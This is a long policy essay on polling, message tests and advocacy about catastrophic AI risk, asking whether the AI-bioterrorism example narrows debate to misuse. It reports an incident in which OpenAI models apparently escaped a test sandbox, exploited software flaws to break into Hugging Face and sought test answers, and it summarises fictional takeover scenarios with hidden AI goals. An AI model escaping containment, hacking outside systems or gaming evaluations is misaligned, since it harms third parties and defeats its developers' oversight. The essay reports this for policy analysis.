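Medicine is also where people have the highest hopes for AI. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI's effect on seven areas of life. Medical research was the only one in which most (57%) expected a positive effect, compared with 19% for the economy. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies public opinion on AI, found the greatest optimism about "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". Respondents were probably thinking of vaccines rather than terrorism. Still, a warning that AI could cause a pandemic conflicts with one of the few benefits people expect from it.

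The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which compares the risk from AI with pandemics, was fairly popular with the public. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed and gave reasons, many thought other threats were more urgent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

### Support for rules, and what it can't tell us

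*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given a choice between mandatory safety and security standards for AI developers and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. Support was similar among Democrats (82%) and Republicans (77%). Respondents came from online panels that people join voluntarily, and the margin of error was 4.2 points, but no plausible error would reverse so large a gap.

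The poll can't show whether the biological example persuaded voters. The winning option mentioned bioweapons and AI evading human control in the same sentence. A voter could have chosen it because of one danger, because of both, or because the alternative left all responsibility with users. All respondents read the same description, so they can't be compared with a group that didn't see the word "bioweapons".

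The full wording, published as the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows how support varied with the dangers each question named.

| What the question proposed | Dangers named | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety tests of the most advanced models | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 59% | 23% |
| Formal safety review before release | None in particular | 65% | 19% |
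| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Weaponisation by "bad actors" | 71% | 13% |
| Standards instead of no regulation | Bioweapons and evading human control | 78% | 8% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Loss of control | 82% | 8% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control | Loss of control | 84% | 7% |

Differences in question format explain too much of the gap to conclude that bioweapons are the weakest argument and loss of control the strongest. The two questions about control asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree when nobody offers an objection. The questions about tests and reviews included critics' arguments about red tape and slower innovation.

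The question about weapons also differed in that it described tests the Trump administration was already running with AI companies. That may be why it was more popular with Republicans (65%) than with Democrats (56%), or Republicans may respond more to talk of national security.

Support for frontier limits depends even more on the alternative. In the institute's survey, 63% preferred a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's when the other choice was no regulation, but only 21% did when the other choice was mandatory standards.

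Other pollsters also found public support for AI regulation. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, nearly eight in ten registered voters called government action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

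In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

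Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how serious the risks of AI are than about what to do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. But Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that similar shares of both parties told the polling centre AP-NORC that the government should make human control of AI a high priority. Because support for human control is already broad, a message about pandemics can raise it only a little.

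### Does fear lead to support?

People who see more danger in AI usually want more rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found this in a survey of seven countries, where ideology and trust in government made little difference. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, contrary to the study's hypothesis. The paper suggests that some people who call AI "high risk" may only mean that it matters a great deal.

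The biological example could similarly lead a person who fears a hostile state's weapons programme to want American AI companies to go faster.

Experiments are better evidence than correlations because researchers decide who reads what. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms.

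Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, measured all three kinds of effect. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised belief in the existential risk the most. In the control group, 2% of people gave the risk the highest score on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised support slightly more than the others, though that difference could be chance. Both fear and the belief that regulation would work increased support for the agency.

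The frightening article was the most effective at building support for a six-month pause on some AI development, which would be a limit on frontier AI. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles also said they were slightly more willing to look for information or talk about the risks, but people often say they will do more than they do.

Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could have caused its effect. If the finding about effective regulation is right, though, the biological example has an advantage, because people can picture a filter on a chatbot or a check on a DNA order, although neither would limit frontier AI development. The study can't settle whether the example has this advantage, since each of the three articles described both misuse and loss of control.

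### Voters who expect extinction and vote on something else

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so about 2% did both.

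Saying that voters "don't care" is probably too harsh. A voter can have only two top issues, and someone who expects extinction in forty years may still worry more about the rent. People may also tell a pollster "likely" without much thought. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

Belief in a catastrophe therefore does not reliably predict political behaviour, which limits what the biological example can achieve. Even if it convinced everyone who now doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, most of them might join the 25%.

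### The October 2025 message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings might make people act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the country by gender, age, region, education and presidential vote.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

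They used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each.

A person might see messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction on one screen, and pick jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, because jobs comes above the other three and both children and weapons come above extinction. Only children and weapons remain unranked against each other, and the person's choices on another screen may rank them. Each message appeared about 3,500 times over the whole survey. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often gets a score near zero.

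The method stops people from rating everything as important, which they tend to do when a survey asks about each message separately.

Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did very well, and the three of them varied least in their scores, so that theme worked however the researchers phrased it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling themes, though one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for mental health.

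Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall. It came last or second to last with most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth. The weapons theme did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a concern with security.

So the weapons theme was more persuasive than extinction, as campaigners who use the biological example would expect. But the theme covered weapons of mass destruction in general, and nuclear weapons may explain some of its appeal. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that worries about global security had raised the scores, and noted that the survey took place days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The test doesn't measure how well a message about a chatbot and a virus would do.

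A ranking also doesn't measure how much any message affects people. Everyone saw messages on all the themes, so there was no control group, and even the top-ranked message might have made people almost no more likely to act. The messages didn't all support the same policy either. Somebody persuaded by a warning about jobs may sign a petition for retraining grants, which wouldn't limit frontier AI. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the worry to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

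Trippenbach and colleagues found some evidence of people's actual behaviour in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Statement on AI Risk came out, and the Bletchley summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. They caution that searches are volatile and don't predict lasting involvement. Still, the death of a named person led people to look up regulation, as Keck and Sikkink's work on campaigns would suggest. It is unclear whether the identifiable victim effect played a part.

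### The model that escaped

In July 2026 campaigners got a real incident to talk about when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) explains that an AI agent got out of its isolated test environment, exploited unknown software flaws and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

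The incident killed nobody and caused no permanent loss of control, but a system had acted against its developer's intentions in the outside world. Until then, campaigners had mostly had to illustrate such behaviour with laboratory experiments and films.

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages before and after the news. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises its focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages persuade them.

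The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, and both groups found the future dangers plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

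They also brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Films had been a reason to dismiss the danger before the incident, but afterward they gave people something familiar to compare it with. The August script also included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have helped.

Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are small. It also didn't assign people to scripts at random. The August groups had different participants, and the script had changed in other ways, including a new passage on AI as dehumanising. The change in reaction was large enough that the incident probably explains much of it, but the exact share is unknown.

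In July, participants backed all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The six were government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a kill switch, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI laws if Congress doesn't, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted them grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". This is evidence against the theory that campaigners must first frighten people with a pandemic. It is less useful for judging support for limits on frontier AI, because none of the six would cap what companies may build.

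None of the scripts in these tests was specifically about biological attack. Engagious included catastrophic misuse by humans among the future problems, after current harms and the Hugging Face story, so a real case of AI going wrong also made a warning about misuse more believable. There is no such real case of a biological attack using AI.

Another advantage of the escape for campaigners is that they can blame the company directly. The National (2026) quoted a widely shared LinkedIn post whose writer complained that talk of "rogue" models distracted from what OpenAI had done. Campaigners who describe the incident as a machine rebelling may be excusing the company.

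### Voters and officials

Advocates have mostly used the biological example on officials, legislators and executives rather than the public. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. Only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, so a message with modest public appeal can still have a large effect on policy if it convinces a committee chairman.

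Officials also hear the warning under better conditions, since companies can brief them in private, while a voter sees a few seconds of video. Officials may already work on weapons, and they know which agency would write the rules. The warning is also less persuasive to the public because many people distrust those who give it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who have been some of the main sources of the biological warning.

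Experts take the danger seriously but don't agree that it is the top concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose three concerns for the period to 2030. The largest share, 26.8%, chose weapons and cyberattacks, which the survey treated as one category, and 23.5% chose the concentration of power.

Educated audiences can also accept the argument about loss of control if they have time to consider it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described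 experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it.

People who attend such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% shows. Still, warnings about extinction did badly in the October 2025 test, where people read a short message, and well at Harvard, where they heard a talk and a debate. The biological example may have its biggest advantage when a speaker has only a sentence or two, which would make it less necessary in a Senate office than in an advertisement.

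Advocates have recently shifted their attention to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that some groups were now paying for online videos. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

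The change makes sense because rules that only insiders want are easy to remove. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, most voters had no reason to notice. But view counts measure only attention, and nobody has published figures on how many viewers of such videos went on to contact a politician.

The escape drew attention from both audiences. The National reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called it "extremely alarming". Bailey, writing for the pro-market American Enterprise Institute, treated it as a serious governance question.

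### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet tested how persuasive the biological example is by randomly assigning people to read a message about a biological attack, a cyberattack or loss of control, or nothing about danger. The three messages would need the same length, tone and speaker, and a similar number of victims. Otherwise the effect of a larger death toll could be mistaken for the effect of biology.

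After seeing the messages, people should be asked how likely they think the danger is and whether they support specific frontier limits, such as licences or a cap on the growth of capabilities. They should also be asked about their support for filters and for checks on DNA orders. If the biological message raised support for filters and DNA checks but not for limits, it would be raising support for different measures from the ones many campaigners want. To measure action, the researchers could offer a real petition and count signatures, then return a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.

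The experiment needs more people than most studies so far have had. If 60% of the control group supported a limit, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of four groups, or about 6,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%.

No such comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though several studies come close:

- FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used random assignment and a control group, with 7,867 American adults in three surveys, but all of its messages were about bias in AI.
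- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave people reading packets about AI risks and varied whether the language made AI sound human, so the danger itself was not what differed between groups.
- *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to write people into personal stories about distant policy risks. The stories made the risks feel closer but changed policy views unevenly, and the risks had nothing to do with AI. In one of its two experiments, some participants focused on the character's predicament and lost sight of the policy, which could also happen to a vivid story about a bioterrorist.
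- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a magazine article on blocking malicious use of AI. The readings differed in author, style and argument all at once, so they can't isolate one danger.

The cyberattack message would be especially informative now, because it could describe a real event. If it did better than the biological one, campaigners would still need to know whether people were reacting to the type of danger or to the fact that it was real. A fifth group, reading about a hypothetical cyberattack, would separate these two effects. Cost is not a major obstacle, since the AI Policy Institute surveyed its 1,007 voters in two days.

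## Has the example narrowed the debate to misuse?

Someone who fears loss of control might worry more about the biological example succeeding than about it failing, because a senator persuaded by the story of a terrorist with a chatbot could vote for a law against that kind of misuse and consider the matter closed. No experiment has separated the effect of the biological warning from that of other warnings, so the best evidence is what the people who used it went on to ask for and what they got.

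### The argument in premises

The argument that the example narrows the debate has four premises:

1. People who learn about AI catastrophe mainly from a story about a bad user come to think that bad users are the danger.
2. Access controls, refusals and synthesis screening can stop bad users.
3. Companies and governments can put all of these in place without limiting the development of more capable models.
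4. Politicians who have dealt with bad users then see little reason to act on loss of control.

If all four are true, leading with biology makes frontier limits less likely. The argument holds even if nobody exaggerates the biological threat, and it gets stronger if the filters work, because a company that has reliably stopped terrorists can cite its record against a proposed limit on training.

The history of the two government institutes founded around the Bletchley summit fits the argument. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples of what it would study. That June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into CAISI and directed it towards "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nobody had demonstrated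 an AI-assisted biological attack, so the phrase seems to have meant dangers that security officials already recognised.

But both governments also wanted to look friendlier to the AI industry in 2025, and might have dropped the word "safety" even if nobody had mentioned a pandemic. The British institute's research also changed less than its name did. In July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

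The June 2026 letter on DNA orders is a second piece of evidence. The company heads were warning about AI, but they wanted Congress to regulate the sale of DNA (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

### Gates's letter to Congress

On 4 December 2026 Bill Gates published an open letter to the Congress that takes office in January. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was warning about human bad actors with abilities that only major nations used to have, not about machines turning against humanity. If misuse were his only concern, the letter would be a clear case of narrowing.

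But the sentence Faisal quotes in support claims only that capabilities useful for software and biology can "help bad actors attack Americans at an unprecedented scale". Gates does not deny there that people could also lose control of AI. In an August essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, he warned that more capable models might turn against people's interests and that "we could lose control". Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) also listed systems that humans struggle to control among his main worries in the essay, alongside cyber and biological risks. Early in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates writes that there is "no limit to how much better" AI can become. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports that he also endorses recent proposals by Amodei and by OpenAI's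 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei's proposals are mostly about loss of control.

Gates's requests are a better guide to his concerns than his emphasis is. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists his seven steps, most of which have nothing to do with terrorism. They include trials of AI in public services, tax rules that favour employing people, and standards for the AI companions that children use. The seventh step, stronger cyber and biological defences with an early warning system, wouldn't restrict any model.

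The fifth step would limit frontier models, but only when a company is ready to release them. Gates wants companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and he wants regulators to have the power to enforce restrictions. He also wants a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. A company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally for a year before any of these limits applied.

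Gates doesn't ask for a slowdown, for reasons he had explained in August. He wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but didn't expect one because geopolitical and economic incentives push too hard the other way. By his own account, then, he didn't think terrorists were the whole problem.

The pandemic example has also led Gates to support mandatory reviews of AI systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that he would happily debate anyone who opposed such reviews for systems that could be weaponised to make new molecules and unleash a pandemic. He rejected the voluntary measures then under discussion. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!" This counts against the first premise, at least for one unusually well-informed person, because his concern about a malicious user led him to favour rules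 on models.

### What controls on users can't reach

Gates's argument moved from the user to the model because controls on users have gaps. Filters do nothing once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model and removed them. They also did little against some of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, whose requests looked like ordinary research. A person who cares only about misuse can therefore conclude fairly quickly that a model with no reliable safeguards shouldn't be public.

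It is much harder to justify a limit on training by pointing to misuse. Misuse starts when an outsider gains access to a model, so the only misuse reason to restrict a model inside the company is that someone might steal it. Loss of control can start earlier. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and in the middle of a test, so neither customer filters nor a rule requiring approval before release could have stopped them.

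Amodei (2026) distinguishes misuse from loss of control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. Most of that work takes place before release.

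The remedies for misuse and loss of control do overlap in testing. An outside evaluator with access to a model for biological tests can also check whether it deceives its testers or tries to copy itself. In June Amodei compared his proposed tests, which cover a list of risks that includes both biological weapons and loss of control, to the technical checks that the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block models only because of risks on that list. A law like this would address both concerns, so a legislator worried about only one of them could still vote for it.

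But the tests he described in June were mainly a condition of deployment. By November he was also proposing evaluators who work inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves AI. The bioterrorist story would not have led him to propose the speed limits.

### The calls to slow down

Politicians and advocates were still interested in loss of control in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures according to its website (Representative Whitesides's office put the number above 1,300). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did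 not yet ask for a slowdown.

The signers don't mention biology. One of them, Anthropic co-founder and chief scientist Jared Kaplan, said in 2025 that the company's model might help a user make something like COVID. He evidently hadn't concluded that stopping such users was enough.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. The essay lists bioterrorism among AI's risks but not among the two reasons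 for slowing down.

He also explained why he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong, so he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He now thinks that even a year or two more could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. None of these steps would halt training, and in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

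Others asked for more. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards written by the government, citing models that had escaped human oversight and companies that hadn't been open about it. The coalition didn't mention biology either. In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety, reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI. In December Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.

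The companies that had backed the narrow measures also called for further ones. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked in September for compulsory tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. Amodei published his June proposal within weeks of signing the letter on DNA.

This record is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, since three years of warnings about bioterrorists didn't stop people from taking loss of control seriously once a real incident had made it believable. But the record is also poor evidence that the biological example won support for limits, because those who called for a slower pace mostly cited other dangers. Limits might still have gained support sooner if advocates had spent 2023 to 2025 talking about loss of control, though with no incident to cite, they might equally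 have failed.

Some people who expect an AI takeover complain instead that a speaker can mention both misuse and takeover and still understate one of them. In his January essay, Amodei objected that the argument for expecting a takeover rests on a hidden assumption that a powerful model will pursue a single narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that this supposed assumption was "a carefully argued conclusion". The choice of example cannot settle this dispute, which is about how AI systems will behave.

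### Stories in which the machine spreads the disease

The example also appears in the best-known stories about loss of control. In these stories the AI itself uses engineered disease to kill people, whereas Amodei leaves open how a model that goes wrong would do so.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, covers both the risk that terrorists will use AI to make bioweapons and the risk that AI systems will release them on their own. Early in the story, a model from the fictional company OpenBrain could help terrorists design bioweapons, and the company reassures the government that it has trained the model to refuse. The refusals address the first risk, but OpenBrain has no good way of knowing its models' goals, and a later model turns out to have goals of its own. In the fatal ending, an oversight committee learns this and votes to keep using the model. AI systems then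 take over much of the economy and release bioweapons only when they have little further need of people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, places the disease earlier. Its fictional AI, Sable, still needs people when it spreads an engineered illness. The sick come to depend on AI for treatment, and AI takes over the jobs of those who die.

These stories let a campaigner move from the familiar danger to the less familiar one without changing the subject. Listeners who accept that a terrorist could start a pandemic with a model's help may also accept that a model could start one for its own reasons. But the campaigner still has to explain the model's motive, which most listeners doubt.

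A listener may also take the wrong policy from the story. Checks on DNA orders might hinder an AI in Sable's position, which still has to work through human institutions. They would be useless at the end of *AI 2027*, when AI systems already run most of what matters. The decisive mistake in that story is the committee's vote. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, and they use the virus only as one illustration of how an AI might win. Showing that this particular virus wouldn't work doesn't refute their argument, but many listeners will think it does.

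### Does the example favour closed companies?

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn this charge.

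The biological example has particular consequences for open-weight models because users can strip out their safeguards. A rule against removable safeguards therefore amounts to a ban on the powerful ones, and Gates has now asked for such a rule. Companies that sell access through their own servers would lose some of their cheapest competitors. The rule would hurt universities, small firms, and countries with no frontier developer of their own. Loss of control is not specific to open models in the same way, since a closed model can escape too, as OpenAI's did.

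A rule isn't wrong just because a company profits from it. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the first serious mistake would be permanent. But defenders of open models are right that the case for restricting them depends on how much they help an attacker. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should measure the extra danger of open models against what people can do with existing tools. The laboratory evidence so far gives little support for banning the open models of 2025. It would support a rule that takes effect when tests show that a model substantially helps attackers. Gates proposes roughly this by limiting his ban to "sufficiently powerful" models.

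If the warnings were meant to get open models outlawed, they have not succeeded so far. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that it didn't have enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them. A year later, Trump's AI plan encouraged developers to release open models.

The calls to slow down are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic only wants to hobble its rivals, because a slowdown would bind the leading companies first, Anthropic included. A critic can answer that a coordinated slowdown helps whoever is ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means to reassure companies that fear falling behind, but people who already suspect Anthropic will take it as an admission of self-interest. Outside testers and a regulator with no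 stake in any company would do more to ease that suspicion than further statements from Amodei.

### Does it crowd out present harms?

Critics have said since 2023 that talk of catastrophe distracts from bias, fraud and lost jobs. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on readers. Institutions, however, have limited budgets and must choose priorities. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, the government announced that it would keep working on chemical and biological weapons but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This did narrow the institute's agenda, although ministers had their own political reasons for avoiding arguments about bias and speech.

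In the American debate of 2026, the two concerns have mostly been raised together. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Gates's letter covered jobs, children's AI companions and bioterrorism. Weingarten, whose union has obvious reasons to worry about jobs and about AI in schools, asked for a limit on frontier models.

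Some crowding out is visible even there. The coalition called binding standards for advanced AI the minimum it would accept, then listed further rules on chatbots for children among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". A parent whose child has died might reasonably reverse that order. But Congress hasn't put catastrophic risks ahead of children's safety. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled, so both groups are still waiting for Congress to act.

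### Does it draw attention from ordinary pandemics?

Some biosecurity specialists fear that a focus on AI and terrorists takes attention from outbreaks that happen without either. Their precedent is the US response to the anthrax letters of 2001, when the government spent heavily on research into likely weapons. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. They complained that grants for work on potential weapons had multiplied while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by about a quarter. Officials replied that the biodefence money hadn't come out of other budgets. Even if that was true, the grants could still draw researchers from diseases such as tuberculosis to anthrax.

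AI companies haven't brought anything like that much money to biosecurity, and the recent cuts to public health had other causes, such as the closure of USAID. The focus on AI is more likely to divert political attention. A health official who gets ten minutes with a senator may spend them on chatbots because the senator has read about them.

How much this matters depends on which remedies follow. Filters on an AI model and checks on DNA orders do nothing about a virus that jumps from a bat to a person. Vaccines, hospital capacity and early detection of unusual illness are useful whatever the source, so money raised by fear of an AI-assisted attack could pay for ordinary preparedness too. Gates asks for an early warning system as part of his seventh step. That system would help in a natural pandemic if it looked for sick people, but mostly wouldn't if it looked for suspicious purchases.

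### A first step or the only step

A rival explanation is that campaigners may lead with biology because they expect governments to agree to something narrow first and to wider measures later. Amodei presented biological risk to the Senate in 2023 as practice for harder problems. In June 2026 he still argued for rules on present dangers now and a foundation for stricter rules later. He wrote that today's models call for something like aircraft regulation, while later ones may look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Gates wants progress with China on cyber and biological risks by the next G7 summit, and Amodei asked the Security Council to start with a ban on AI bioweapons.

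The Biological Weapons Convention was a narrow first step in arms control. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and some governments objected that a partial treaty would postpone the rest. As a compromise, the parties promised in Article IX to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The chemical treaty opened for signature in 1993, 21 years after the biological one.

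Nuclear testing had the opposite outcome. In the 1950s people worried about radioactive fallout, which had turned up in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and declared that they aimed to end all tests. Much of the public pressure to end testing faded once the fallout was gone. The United States carried out most of its tests after that treaty, underground. A comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 but has not come into force.

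Both treaties contained a promise to go further, so that promise can't explain the difference between them. Events outside the treaty, including Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War, gave the chemical negotiations momentum. If AI follows that pattern, a narrow agreement on biology will keep diplomats talking, but something else will have to persuade governments to widen it.

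| | If the example narrows the debate | If it is a first step | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people who led with biology asked for next | Nothing, or more controls on users | Wider rules on models | Amodei asked for speed limits; OpenAI and Gates asked for evaluations before release |
| What became of institutions built partly for misuse | They stay with misuse | They take on loss of control | Britain and the United States put weapons and cyberattacks first in 2025; a draft bill would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities |
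| Order of the laws | Screening passes and interest fades | Screening passes and wider laws follow | State laws covering both dangers passed first; the federal screening bills have not passed |
| Why support for wider rules grew | It doesn't grow | The narrow rules worked | Models broke into other companies' systems, and AI sped up AI research |

The evidence doesn't fully fit either explanation. The people who used the example later asked for wider rules, as sequencing would suggest. But the narrow law that was supposed to come first still hasn't passed, so it can't have helped any later law pass in Congress. The institutions are the best evidence for sequencing, because the American one began in 2023 with Harris's speech about cyberattacks and bioweapons and might now enforce limits on growth. But its change of direction in 2025 is also some of the best evidence for narrowing.

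The next Congress will provide a better test, since Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses. A screening law is probably the easiest of the pending measures to pass, because AI companies and DNA sellers support it and it requires little of either. If Congress passes it and the frontier bills then lose sponsors and hearings, the narrowing argument will have its first strong case in federal law. If the same legislators then pass a testing law that covers loss of control, Amodei's 2023 strategy will look sound, although the Hugging Face incident will also be part of the reason the law passed.
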